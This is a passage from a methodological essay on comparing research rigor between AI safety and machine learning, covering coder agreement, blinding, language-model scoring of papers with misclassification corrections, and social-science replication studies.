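Király and colleagues concluded that at most two of the papers made a complete argument. By their own scores, even those two had neither an uninformed baseline nor a state-of-the-art one, although the rubric requires an uninformed baseline for any claim that a method is useful. They argue that without one, a new method and all its rivals could be worse than guessing. The requirement may be too strict, because this is unlikely on a well-known benchmark where earlier methods have already beaten guessing by a wide margin. That may be why many of the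 110 papers without an uninformed baseline left it out.

Király and colleagues also suggest that standards had probably slipped, because they found formal comparisons in only 3% of papers, while an earlier survey of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003 had found them in up to 53%. However, the earlier survey counted some simpler kinds of comparison. When Király and colleagues looked only at its figures for t-tests, a standard test of the difference between two averages, the range was 4% to 16%.

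The item on state-of-the-art baselines caused the most trouble. Reviewers had to decide whether a paper reported a "justified gold-standard baseline", but machine learning had no agreed way to determine which method was the gold standard. Some reviewers gave credit when they thought a paper's baseline was widely accepted, even if its authors hadn't said so, while others were stricter. Each disagreement also affected the two follow-up items, because reviewers answered those only if they had found no such baseline. For the two papers that stayed unsettled, each of the three reviewers gave a different combination of answers to these items. Király and colleagues concede that they can't tell how much of the 55% figure reflects authors leaving out a baseline and how much reflects reviewers disagreeing about what counts as one.

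The senior reviewer and the second junior agreed least often, on 75% of ratings on average, against 79% for the senior and the first junior and 90% for the two juniors. Király and colleagues don't explain why this pair agreed least. The rarity of some items may have contributed, since the pair's lowest kappas (0.14 to 0.19) are for items that 3% to 9% of papers had. Each pair read only 46 or 47 papers, so a couple of disagreements could change a kappa a lot. But the other pairs had kappas of 0.67 or more on the same items.

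Disagreement about which papers were eligible would fit the numbers better. The agreement figures cover all 139 papers, including the 16 that the reviewers later dropped, and two reviewers who both marked an item "not applicable" counted as agreeing. This probably explains how the item on real-world data could have a kappa as high as 0.67 when 120 of the 121 eligible papers had such data. If the senior reviewer and the second junior disagreed about whether a few papers belonged in the study, their agreement would drop on every item. These two agreed on at most 89% of papers for any item, while each of the other two pairs agreed on more than 95% for at least one.

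### What a first round of coding teaches

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined 164 papers, mostly preprints, that used machine learning to classify tweets. They asked 13 questions about the training data, such as who labeled it and whether the labelers were trained. Five students scored the same papers each week, then met with the project leader to discuss their disagreements.

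In the first round, all five students gave the same answer 67% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time when asked how many people had labeled the data. Most disagreements arose because one student had found a passage that the others had missed, and the others changed their answers once they read it.

Other disagreements came from the questions themselves. Some papers gave the total number of labelers and others gave the number who labeled each tweet, and the instructions didn't say which to record. The team eventually recorded only whether a paper gave any number. Halfway through the round, it also merged categories that nobody could apply consistently and added three questions.

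The team then rechecked all 164 papers under the final rules. If researchers skip that step and score one field before the other, a change in the rules can look like a difference between the fields. Scoring papers from both fields in random order is an easy precaution.

Average agreement rose to 84% in the second round, but the coders may not have improved much, because only two or three people had to match, compared with five in the first round. If each coder independently gives the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 92% of the time, five coders will all match about 66% of the time, while two will match about 85% of the time without being any more reliable. The second-round coders also saw a summary of the earlier answers, so their answers weren't independent of the first round. Some of the progress must have been real, since agreement on the number of labelers rose from 38% to 96%, more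 than the smaller number of coders could explain.

Geiger and colleagues reported raw agreement instead of Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which they said assume that every answer is equally likely. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient makes that assumption, but kappa and alpha estimate how likely each answer is from how often the coders gave it. Geiger and colleagues were right, though, that kappa and alpha are hard to interpret when coders give one answer much more often than the others.

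In the more recent *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Two reviewers independently scored each of 46 papers on 30 items. Agreement varied within this rubric, with raw agreement averaging 68% and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient averaging 0.52.

| Item | Raw agreement | Brennan–Prediger |
|---|---|---|
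| Is the benchmark publicly available? | 95% | 0.94 |
| Does the paper report human performance? | 80% | 0.61 |
| Do the authors work in industry, academia or both? | 73% | 0.64 |
| Does the paper compare its results with other benchmarks? | 61% | 0.22 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 54% | 0.07 |
| How did the authors choose the test questions? | 38% | 0.12 |
| How closely does the task resemble real use? | 32% | 0.15 |

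The reviewers agreed well on whether an object existed but poorly on questions that needed interpretation, which are often more closely related to rigor. They even had trouble agreeing on the authors' type of employer, which must be coded reliably to separate the effect of a field from the effect of its institutions.

Bean and colleagues report that 78% of the 445 papers define what they measure, but two reviewers reading the same paper agreed on this only slightly more than half the time. If both reviewers had answered yes for 78% of papers, they would have matched on about 66% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would have been about −0.36. Bean and colleagues chose the Brennan–Prediger coefficient because it handles lopsided answers better, but it treats 50% agreement as chance, which makes very weak agreement here look slightly better than chance.

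Their rule for items with several permitted answers is also lenient. Two reviewers count as agreeing when the answers they share make up more than 30% of all the answers either one chose, so a reviewer who ticks A and B agrees with one who ticks B and C.

Clearer wording can raise agreement. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) rewrote a checklist after comparing an expert's answers with those of five language models. They split questions that asked two things at once and replaced vague terms with examples of what to look for. Fleiss' kappa across the six raters rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same set of papers. But they also removed the four most troublesome items, which would raise the average even if the raters were no more consistent on the rest.

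### How little a small overlap proves

Researchers often save time by having a second coder score only a few papers. In Navaie's audit, the 83% agreement came from three papers with eight scores each, so the coders matched on 20 of 24. If those 24 scores are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 64% to 93%.

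Even this interval is too narrow, because scores from the same paper aren't independent. One confusing paper can cause several disagreements. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of scores by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of scores per paper and *r* is the correlation between agreement on one score and agreement on another in the same paper. If *r* were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the 24 scores would count as about ten independent ones. The interval would then be about 52% to 96%. The 0.2 is invented, and three papers are too few to estimate the real value.

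Two coders would need to score about 140 papers to estimate 90% agreement on one marker to within about 5 percentage points. A comparison needs that many from each field, since coders who agree on machine learning papers may not agree on forum posts. Rare markers are harder to assess, because if 5% of papers have one, 140 papers will contain only about seven examples. To learn whether coders can recognize a rare marker, researchers can add papers that seem likely to have it, such as those found by a keyword search. They must then leave the added papers out of the prevalence estimate or weight them to match their true share.

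### Agreement without accuracy

Coders who agree can still be wrong. In an invented example, two machine learning researchers check 100 conference papers and 100 forum posts for a discussion of limitations, and 60 of each have one. All 60 papers put it under a heading called "Limitations", and the coders find every one. Only 20 of the 60 posts use that heading. The other 40 have an "epistemic status" note at the top, a forum custom for telling readers how confident the author is. Neither coder recognizes these notes as discussions of limitations, so both count only 20 posts. They agree on every item, with a kappa of 1 in both fields, but report a gap of 40 percentage points when the true rates are equal.

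A third coder with the same training would probably make the same mistake, and a larger overlap sample probably wouldn't reveal it. To measure accuracy, researchers need something to check the scores against. They can test whether a code link works, ask some of the authors where they discuss a point, or have people from both fields search a few papers exhaustively. This is easier for some items than others. Bilgin and colleagues measured only agreement because they thought there was no absolute right answer to whether an article follows a reporting guideline.

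Reviewers' experience can also affect scores. Bilgin and colleagues found that junior reviewers mostly agreed with the authors' own checklists on whether an article reported its sensitivity analyses (checks of whether a result survives different assumptions), and they suggest that senior reviewers apply stricter standards. Their panel had only one senior reviewer, so this could be one person's habit. Still, a study that gave safety papers to students and machine learning papers to professors could create a gap between the two fields' scores through this difference in standards.

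The coders' home field could have a similar effect. Coders know where papers in their own field put things, which baselines the field accepts, and which omissions are harmless. Familiarity could also make them harsher, because they know the usual tricks. The best protection is to have coders from each field score papers from both, as in this invented example.

| Coders' home field | Safety papers that pass | Machine learning papers that pass |
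|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 60% | 50% |
| Machine learning | 45% | 55% |

A team of only machine learning researchers would report that AI safety is 10 points behind, and a team of only safety researchers would report that it is 10 points ahead. A mixed team that averaged its scores would put both fields at 52.5%, but the fields may not actually be equal. The coders are applying the rule differently, so the researchers should find the papers the two groups disagree about and rewrite the rule before they compare the fields.

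### Blinding and its limits

Researchers can also hide from coders who wrote a paper and where it appeared. Someone outside the coding team removes the names, affiliations, acknowledgments, funding statements and venue, then converts the text to a plain format. This should reduce the influence of reputation, but a separate coder has to score items that depend on the removed material, such as working code links or declared conflicts of interest.

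House style will often reveal the field anyway. An epistemic status note points to a forum, a "Broader Impact" section to a conference, and experiments on an unreleased model to the company that owns it. Editors could rewrite these passages, but they might remove features the coders are meant to score. The subject is even harder to hide, because editing can't make a paper about AI systems that deceive their developers look like one about faster image classification.

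Researchers can therefore hide a paper's authors from coders more easily than they can hide its field. After scoring each paper, coders can guess its field, venue and type of institution, and the researchers can report how often the guesses were right. If coders nearly always identify the field, the researchers should not describe the study as blind to it.

Another option is for one coder to copy out every passage relevant to an item and for a second coder, who sees only those passages, to decide whether they satisfy it. The second coder will have fewer clues to the paper's origin. But most of the disagreements in Geiger's project arose because coders missed passages, and blinding the second coder doesn't prevent that. Two people, preferably one from each field, should therefore search each paper.

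### Settling disagreements

After coders score independently, the team still needs one answer for each item. Király's team used a majority vote, while Geiger's discussed each case and let the leader decide if the students couldn't agree. Discussion works well when a coder has missed a passage, because pointing it out usually settles the disagreement. It is riskier for matters of judgment, where junior coders may defer to the leader, whose view then becomes the rule.

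When two coders from different fields disagree and a third casts the deciding vote, the third coder's background can decide the result on items where the fields have different customs. Researchers can choose the third coder's field at random for each paper, or calculate the final comparison twice, settling the disputed scores in favor of each coder in turn. If the ranking of the fields changes between the two calculations, the result depends on the third coder.

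Neither method corrects an error that both original coders made, since the third coder sees only disputed papers. Sending a random sample of undisputed papers to the third coder would catch some of these errors.

The team should calculate agreement from the original scores, before any discussion and without discarding hard cases. *Identifying Quality Indicators* describes an earlier study of student writing that calculated kappa only on the sentences where most annotators agreed, which was bound to make the annotators look more reliable.

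### Reporting agreement for each field

A single agreement figure for the whole study can hide unreliable coding in one field. Suppose the common-marker and rare-marker examples describe the same marker in two fields. Across the combined 200 papers, the coders both answer yes for 45, both answer no for 135, and disagree on 20. Kappa for the combined sample is about 0.75, even though the coders never agree on a yes in one of the two fields. By the guideline that Király and colleagues used, 0.75 is at the border between "fair to good" and "excellent".

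For each marker, researchers should therefore publish the four counts (both coders yes, both no, and each coder alone saying yes) separately for AI safety and for machine learning. Readers can calculate any agreement coefficient for a yes-or-no marker from those counts. Researchers should also report how many papers two coders scored in each field, with an interval that allows for several scores coming from the same paper. They should describe each coder's home field and experience, and report how many scores adjudication changed in each direction. For example, if adjudicators changed 15 answers from no to yes for machine learning papers but only two for safety papers, the coders may have missed more in the machine learning papers, or the adjudicators may have searched those papers harder.

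## Scoring papers with software and language models

Hardwicke's team took 17 months to score 250 articles. Software can score millions, so researchers could compare whole fields instead of small samples. But if the software makes more mistakes in one field than in the other, the comparison can be off by several percentage points, and scoring more papers doesn't reduce that error.

### From text mining to language models

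Early tools looked for particular words and patterns. Serghiou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature*, searched 2.75 million open-access articles for shared data, shared code, registered protocols, and statements about funding and conflicts of interest. Their rules worked well on the funding and conflict-of-interest statements, which tend to use standard phrases, but less well on shared code, partly because they didn't cover some less popular sites where researchers post it.

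The Rigor and Transparency Index covers more items. *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index* (2022) describes SciScore, a program that combines text patterns with trained language-processing models to detect 27 kinds of item in over two million biomedical papers. The average score rose from 2.29 out of 10 in 1997 to 4.13 in 2020. The score compares the items found with a list of expected items, which always includes randomization, blinding and a power analysis (a calculation of how large the sample needs to be). A machine learning paper that compares two networks on a benchmark would therefore lose points for lacking blinding.

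The index's developers tested it on papers from a cancer biology replication project. The replication papers averaged 7.61 and the original papers 3.39, which the developers took as evidence that the score can stand in for replicability. I think this evidence is weak, because researchers who repeat someone else's experiment have an obvious reason to describe their methods in detail, and the test doesn't show that high-scoring original papers replicate more often than low-scoring ones.

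In *On the Rigour of Scientific Writing*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the signs of rigor from data, because biomedical checklists don't transfer easily to other fields. They trained a classifier on 988 computer science papers from the UK's national assessment of university research. The assessment publishes its ratings by institution, not by paper, so they used papers from institutions with mostly top ratings, such as Oxford, as examples of high rigor. They gave the classifier only abstracts and introductions. It may therefore have learned how researchers at highly rated universities write introductions, which reflects prestige more than rigor.

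Large language models removed much of the work of building tools to score papers. A researcher can give the model a rubric item as a plain-English question, with a few examples, and the model can recognize an answer in wording that a hand-written rule would miss. The researcher still has to check how often the model is wrong.

### Scoring 56,800 conference papers

The largest study of this kind in AI is by Coakley and colleagues, who scored 56,800 main-track papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, published between 2014 and 2024. They began with the 400 papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo had scored by hand. For each of 20 items, they wrote a prompt with examples of text that should and shouldn't count. The language model had to answer and quote the supporting passage. They compared its answers with the hand scores, read the quotes behind its mistakes, revised the prompts and repeated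 the process until its performance stopped improving.

They considered 17 models and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because of its price. Reading all the papers would cost about $220 in input charges, and they ruled out commercial models that would cost more than $300. After the full run, they hand-scored another 160 papers drawn at random from the whole collection to check whether the prompts worked beyond the papers used to write them.

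They kept seven markers for the main analysis: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in program-like steps), open code, open datasets, the split between training and test data, hardware, software versions, and the experiment's settings. The model also sorted papers into empirical and theoretical, and the results below are for the 52,328 empirical ones.

| Share of empirical papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
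|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven markers | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The model counted a paper's code as open if the paper mentioned a link to it. Gundersen and Kjensmo had also checked whether the link worked, but the model couldn't, so a paper got full credit even if the link was dead or the repository was half empty. Other rubrics allow more than yes-or-no answers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for dataset papers that can distinguish, for example, labels written by people from labels written partly by a language model.

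Coakley and colleagues also tested whether conference checklists had improved documentation. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR introduced an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. For each marker at each conference, they compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after the change. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Code sharing was already rising by about 4 percentage points a year before the first checklist. Hardware was the clear exception, with authors reporting it more often at all five conferences and the steepest rise at NeurIPS.

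Not every checklist covered all seven markers, which could have diluted an effect. But even in the 26 cases where the conference's own checklist or guideline included the marker, improvement sped up in only 12. A more serious weakness is that the test compares slopes. If a checklist caused a single jump in its first year and documentation then leveled off, the later slope would be flat and the checklist would seem useless. ICML also had only two years of data after its change, and open datasets were already so common that their use had little room to increase. The finding is good evidence that checklists didn't start the trend, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

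### What the selection rules removed

Thirteen of the original items did not become markers in the main analysis, including most of those that mattered for reasoning. Coakley and colleagues kept an item only if at least 25 of the hand-scored papers had it and at least 25 lacked it. This removed hypotheses, which only 17 of the 400 papers stated, along with research questions (20), research methods (5) and predictions (4). They also gave priority to items that matter for reproducibility.

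Finally, the model had to reach an F1 score of at least 75%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of papers with the item that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the 160-paper check, precision for open code was 88.9% and recall was 97.3%, so F1 was 92.9%. F1 is more informative than accuracy when an item is rare. The model's answers on hypotheses were 94% accurate, but their F1 was only 54%. A program that always answered no would have been right for 383 of the 400 papers, or 96%.

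The F1 rule removed the problem description and the goal, both at 65.7%, and the paper's contribution, which missed the cutoff by a tenth of a point. Authors express these in many ways, and the model often couldn't recognize them. Coakley and colleagues say that the excluded items aren't necessarily less important. But the seven remaining markers are those that software could detect reliably, and a paper can have all of them while testing a confused hypothesis. If safety papers were better reasoned than machine learning papers but documented their hardware less often, these markers would show only the difference in hardware documentation.

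A larger or newer model might meet the standard on more items. To find out whether a model can recognize hypotheses, researchers could hand-score more papers that contain them.

The items that passed also varied in reliability. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of papers *without* an item that the model correctly marks as lacking it. Coakley and colleagues don't list specificity for the 160-paper check, but readers can calculate it from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

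| Marker | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| Open code | 93% | 97% | 90% |
| Open datasets | 96% | 98% | 83% |
| Dataset splits | 81% | 80% | 91% |
| Hardware | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Software versions | 81% | 93% | 97% |
| Experiment settings | 86% | 99% | 47% |

The F1 in the last row is respectable, but the model passed 31 of the 59 papers that didn't adequately describe their experiment settings. It therefore estimated that 82% of the sample described them adequately, when the true figure was 63%. F1 doesn't count papers that the model correctly marks as lacking an item, so it can stay high despite such errors when most papers have the item. Researchers who want to estimate prevalence need both sensitivity and specificity.

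Some mistakes also depended on the kind of study. Many of the errors on dataset splits occurred in papers that deliberately used no validation set (data held back for tuning). Under the prompt, their descriptions counted as incomplete. A field where that design is common would score lower even if it documented its work just as carefully.

### Language models beside human reviewers

Bilgin and colleagues used STROBE, a checklist for observational medical studies, to compare two language models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with their five reviewers and the articles' own authors. The models received two articles with human scores as examples, then scored each of the 17 articles once in a fresh chat. They had to answer yes, no or not applicable, without inferring missing details.

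Both models agreed perfectly with all the reviewers and authors on easy items such as the objectives and the limitations. But Gemini's agreement with the senior reviewer was worse than chance (AC1 = −0.25) on whether the authors had explained how they handled participants who dropped out. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models depend on literal wording, while an experienced reviewer can work out what happened from a table or flowchart, but they didn't examine the disputed cases to check this.

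The two models sometimes agreed more with each other than with people. On an item about how authors divided continuous measurements into categories, the models agreed moderately with each other and the human groups largely agreed among themselves, but agreement between models and humans was only slight to fair. A team that used a second model to check the first could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation. On other items, the choice of model mattered. For example, ChatGPT's agreement with authors about whether an article reported its missing data was 0.73, and Gemini's was 0.30.

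Bilgin and colleagues screened 189 manuscripts and could use only the 17 with a complete, accessible checklist, so the sample is small and probably makes the results look better than they should. Even so, the models did best on the items that need the least judgment, much as the human coders did in Bean's study of benchmarks.

### Searching for mistakes

Researchers have also used language models to look for errors in papers, which is closer to measuring rigor than checking whether a paper has a code link. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal TMLR. They limited it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and numbers that differ between the text and a table. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. The average for NeurIPS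 papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Some false alarms came from file conversion. In one case, the software lost a square root sign while reading a PDF, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. To find out how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If both percentages held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

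That estimate is rough because the checker's own developers verified its flags, and all 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker rated potentially serious. Seriousness was also hard to judge. Of the 100 confirmed mistakes that at least one of the checker and the human reviewer rated serious, both rated 62 as serious.

Other recent studies report very different rates of false alarms.

| Study and tool | Planted errors found | Flags judged false | Who judged the flags |
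|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 checker, machine learning papers | 60% | 17% | The study's authors |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, three models with long prompts, machine learning papers | 51–81% | 11.5–22.7% | Language models and calculation software |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, same models and prompts, astrophysics papers | 37–61% | Under 9% | Language models and calculation software |
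| *sciwrite-lint*, papers from several sciences | 98.5% | 60%, with another 26% uncertain | A language model |

The last tool, *sciwrite-lint* (2026), shows why tests with planted errors aren't enough. It found 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references, with no false alarms. But when its developers ran the full program on real papers and checked 379 of its top findings, only 14% were correct. Most of the false alarms came from PDFs whose references lacked digital identifiers, so the program had to search for them by title. If one field posts its papers in a format that the software reads badly, those papers will seem to have more errors.

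*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a tool's accuracy can differ between fields. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints and gave the preprints to twelve AI reviewers. With the same long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of the errors in astrophysics and 72% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 found 61% and 81% respectively. The largest differences were in misrepresented citations, of which GPT-5.5 found 18% in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning.

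Zubeldia and colleagues think the models recall the machine learning literature better and can often spot a false citation from memory. Their own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, changed much less, from 47% to 53%. However, different language models planted the errors in the two fields, and more of the machine learning citations could be faulted from general knowledge, so some of the gap may exist because the machine learning errors were easier to spot. The sample was also only 15 papers per field, all from a single day, so the exact figures could change a good deal. If Zubeldia and colleagues are right about memory, this matters for AI safety, because a model that recalls mainstream benchmarks better than forum debates could miss more errors in safety work and make it look more rigorous.

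The share of flags that are false is also a poor basis for comparing fields, because it depends on how many errors the papers contain. Suppose a tool finds 60% of errors and raises one false alarm per paper. In a field with five errors per paper, it averages three correct flags and one false alarm per paper, so 25% of its flags are false. In a field with one error per paper, it averages 0.6 correct flags and one false alarm, so 62.5% are false, though the tool works equally well in both fields.

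Studies also differ in how they score error detection. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 83 papers with 91 known errors and counts any other flag as false. If the papers contain other errors, finding them lowers a tool's score. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) measures how many of 100 planted errors each system finds but doesn't measure false alarms. It also warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

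### How a tool can create a gap

It is easiest to see how scoring errors affect a comparison with a yes-or-no marker. In this invented example, a tool scores 1,000 conference papers from one field and 1,000 forum posts from another. In each set, 300 have the marker and the tool's specificity is 95%. Its sensitivity is 90% on the papers but only 60% on the posts, perhaps because forum authors describe the same practice in less standard words.

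| | Conference papers | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly have the marker | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly found | 270 | 180 |
| Wrongly credited | 35 | 35 |
| Total the tool reports | 305 | 215 |
| Observed prevalence | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The tool reports a gap of 9 percentage points between two fields that are equal. Scoring a million papers from each field would give the same gap with a much narrower confidence interval, making the false result look more convincing.

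Researchers can correct for this if they know the tool's sensitivity and specificity in each field. If *p* is the true prevalence, the observed rate is the share correctly found plus the share wrongly credited:

observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.30 for the conference papers and (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.30 for the forum posts, which returns both fields to 30%.

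Even if a tool is equally accurate in both fields, its errors shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90% in both fields, and the true rates are 50% and 30%. The tool will report 45% and 31%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. In general, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.7. If accuracy differs between the fields, the errors can create a false difference, or hide or reverse a real one.

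Serghiou and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for their own tool. The software found shared code in 1.2% of articles, and they estimated the true figure at 2.5%, with an interval from 1.2% to 4.7%. They estimated the tool's sensitivity for code at 59%, but the interval ran from 34% to 94% because the estimate depended heavily on one article the tool had missed. They also warned that the tool's average accuracy might not hold within each field. The tool found shared data in 29% of biology articles and 7% of medical ones. Software error probably can't explain all of a gap that large, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

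The correction can also be applied to the rise in code sharing at AI conferences, but the result depends on which accuracy estimate is used. In the 160-paper check, the model's specificity for open code was about 90%, which lowers the observed rates from 13% to 3% in 2014 and from 69% to 67% in 2024. On the 400 older papers, the model made only about 11 mistakes on this marker, so its specificity there was at least 97%. Using 97% gives corrected rates of about 11% and 70%. The 3% is probably too low, because hand scoring found code in 29 of the 325 empirical papers among those 400, or 9%.

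The model may have been more accurate on the older papers because Coakley and colleagues had tuned the prompts on them, or because newer papers contain more links to other people's code. The large rise remains after either correction, but either would invalidate a comparison that depended on the difference between 3% and 11%.

### Validating the tool for each kind of venue

A tool for comparing AI safety with machine learning therefore needs a separate accuracy test for each type of venue within each field. Accuracy figures from safety conference papers can't be applied to all safety work. If half the safety sample in the earlier example came from conferences and half from forums, the tool would report a prevalence of 26%. Correcting that with the conference accuracy figures would give 24.7%, more than 5 points below the true prevalence.

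Each test requires people to score a random sample by hand, and the samples can't be tiny. Suppose researchers estimate the 60% sensitivity from 50 forum posts that have the marker. The 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 46% to 72%, and the corrected prevalence could range from about 24% to 40%, even if they knew the specificity exactly. At a true prevalence of 30%, they would have to hand-score about 170 posts to find those 50. Low sensitivity makes the problem worse because the correction divides by a smaller number, which magnifies every other error.

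The hand scores also have to be right. If the coders and the model both overlook the forums' "epistemic status" notes, the correction won't fix the error. Coders from both fields should therefore score the validation papers without seeing the model's answers. The researchers should also choose the prompt and model version before the test and keep them unchanged, since the accuracy figures apply only to the version they tested. A company can update or withdraw its model.

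## Repeating studies and analyzing reported results

A coder or a program can find a confidence interval in a paper, but the text alone won't show whether a second experiment would give a similar result. Most readers care more about whether the result would repeat. If researchers report that a training method stops a model from lying, a company that wants to use the method needs to know whether it will work again.

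Other researchers can test a result by rerunning the same analysis on the same data (reproducibility), trying other reasonable analyses on that data (robustness), or asking the same question with new data (replicability). A paper's score on a rubric is at best a prediction of how it would do on these tests, and sometimes a poor one. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) found that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction under other analyses. It also found no correlation between robustness and whether a paper's data were available, which is a standard item on rubrics.

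One reason these tests are hard to compare between fields is that more experienced teams in the same project found less robustness, so a field could look worse because more experienced analysts checked it. The amount of work required is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between a field where 49% of papers replicate and one where 59% do, researchers would need to repeat about 390 studies from each.

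### One protocol for six disciplines

The best comparison so far comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted data to test how well people and software can predict which published claims will hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's attempts to repeat studies with new data.

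They started with a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and made 1,500 of them eligible. Every paper had to make a positive claim and support it with a statistical test. Research teams then chose papers that suited their expertise and wrote a plan for each replication. Independent reviewers and, if willing, an original author critiqued the plan, and the team registered it before starting. Some teams collected new data, while others used existing data that the original authors hadn't used. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

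The teams finished replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They found a significant result in the original direction for 151, or 55%. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also weighted the claims to count every paper equally. By that measure, 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49.3%, with a 95% interval from 43.8% to 54.7%.

The table shows the results by discipline. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the counts by Wilson's method as if the fractional counts were whole papers. The last column shows the median correlation, a measure of effect size.

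| Discipline | Papers replicated | Share | Approximate 95% interval | Correlation, original → replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 32–63% | 0.24 → 0.10 |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 25–62% | 0.28 → 0.13 |
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 37–83% | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 29–74% | 0.16 → 0.05 |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 37–61% | 0.29 → 0.11 |
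| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 30–72% | 0.10 → 0.03 |

Education's replication rate is 21 percentage points higher than that of economics, but two more failed replications would have put education at 48%, below psychology. Differences at least this large would be common if all six disciplines had the same true rate (*p* = 0.76). The results don't show that the disciplines are equally replicable either, because the intervals are wide enough to allow large differences.

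The replications also differed between fields, despite a shared protocol. Teams in business and psychology mostly collected new data, while those in education and sociology mostly used existing data. Across the whole project, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications with new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those with existing data. Education's small decline may therefore reflect its replications' use of existing data more than the quality of its research.

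Feasibility also affected which studies were repeated. Teams started work on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those with finished replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. Tyner and colleagues point out that expensive studies, which teams were less likely to repeat, could be more replicable than cheap ones, less replicable, or about the same.

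### Thirteen definitions of success

A significant result in the same direction is only one definition of a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Here are six of the definitions.

| A replication succeeds if | Papers that succeed |
|---|---|
| The original and the replication, pooled, give a significant effect | 74.8% |
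| Its effect isn't clearly too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Its effect falls in the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both studies | 51.2% |
| It finds a significant effect in the same direction | 49.3% |
| Its effect falls inside the original's confidence interval | 38.6% |
| The original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% |

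Pooling gives the highest rate partly because it counts the original evidence again, and every original study in the sample was positive. A replication can fail the confidence-interval tests even if it finds a larger effect than the original. Some of the spread in rates also comes from differences in the samples, because not every definition could be applied to every paper.

The right definition of a successful replication depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether a treatment does anything needs to know only the direction of the effect, but weighing the treatment's benefits against its drawbacks requires the size. A fair comparison of two fields would choose a definition in advance or show that the fields rank the same under several definitions.

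Reanalysis of old data has the same problem. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports a project in which at least five analysts independently reanalyzed a claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, and 57% matched within a tolerance four times as wide, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study.

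A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, however failure is defined. The second team may have been unlucky, made a mistake, or changed something that mattered. Both studies may also share a faulty measure, so a successful replication doesn't prove the original right. Some shrinkage in effect sizes was inevitable in SCORE because it selected only significant results. Such selection favors studies that overestimated their effects by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the replication.

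### Data that nobody can check

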